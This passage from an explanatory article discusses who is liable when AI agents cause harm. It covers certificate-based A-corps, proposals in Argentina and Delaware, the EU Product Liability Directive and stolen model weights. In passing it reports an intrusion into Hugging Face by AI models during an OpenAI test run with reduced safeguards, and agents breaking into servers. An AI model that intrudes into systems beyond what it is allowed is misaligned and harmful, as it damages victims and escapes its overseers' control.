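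The A-corp proposal depends on a certificate instead, so nobody has to work out which model or copy was acting. An A-corp's human owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But Arbel and colleagues say that an A-corp has legally done nothing unless someone presents its certificate. This rule is sensible for contracts and payments but much less helpful after an intrusion, because an agent breaking into a server has no reason to present a certificate. The victim would have to prove whose agent it was by other means.

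Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a proposal from President Milei for companies run by AI agents, and that Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues are unsure that legal personhood for agents is needed, since existing law on negligence, property and corporations can hold people responsible for their agents. They also worry that owners would use personhood to shift liability onto an agent.

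The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with some of these difficulties without creating a new kind of legal person. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer.

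If the victim can't find out who made the product, the directive can also hold a distributor liable for failing to name the maker, or its own supplier, within a month. That could give resellers of AI models a strong reason to keep records of where their models come from. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that would cover many hobbyists' fine-tuned models. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness.

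Responsibility can also follow from what a person or company did before the harm. The DeepLearning.AI article on the Hugging Face intrusion argues that "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." By that standard, OpenAI was responsible because it ran the test with reduced safeguards, regardless of how many models took part. OpenAI named two, while an unnamed source told Bloomberg there was a third. The same standard would apply to a fine-tuner who deliberately removed a model's safety training, once someone had identified that person.

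When someone uses stolen weights to cause harm, the developer who lost them may be the only defendant with money. Making the developer pay would compensate some victims and give every developer a reason to spend more on security. It would also make a company pay for the results of a crime committed against it, possibly by a state that no private company could have stopped. Anyone suing would first have to show that the weights came from that developer, which is difficult if the thief has altered them and runs them on a private server.
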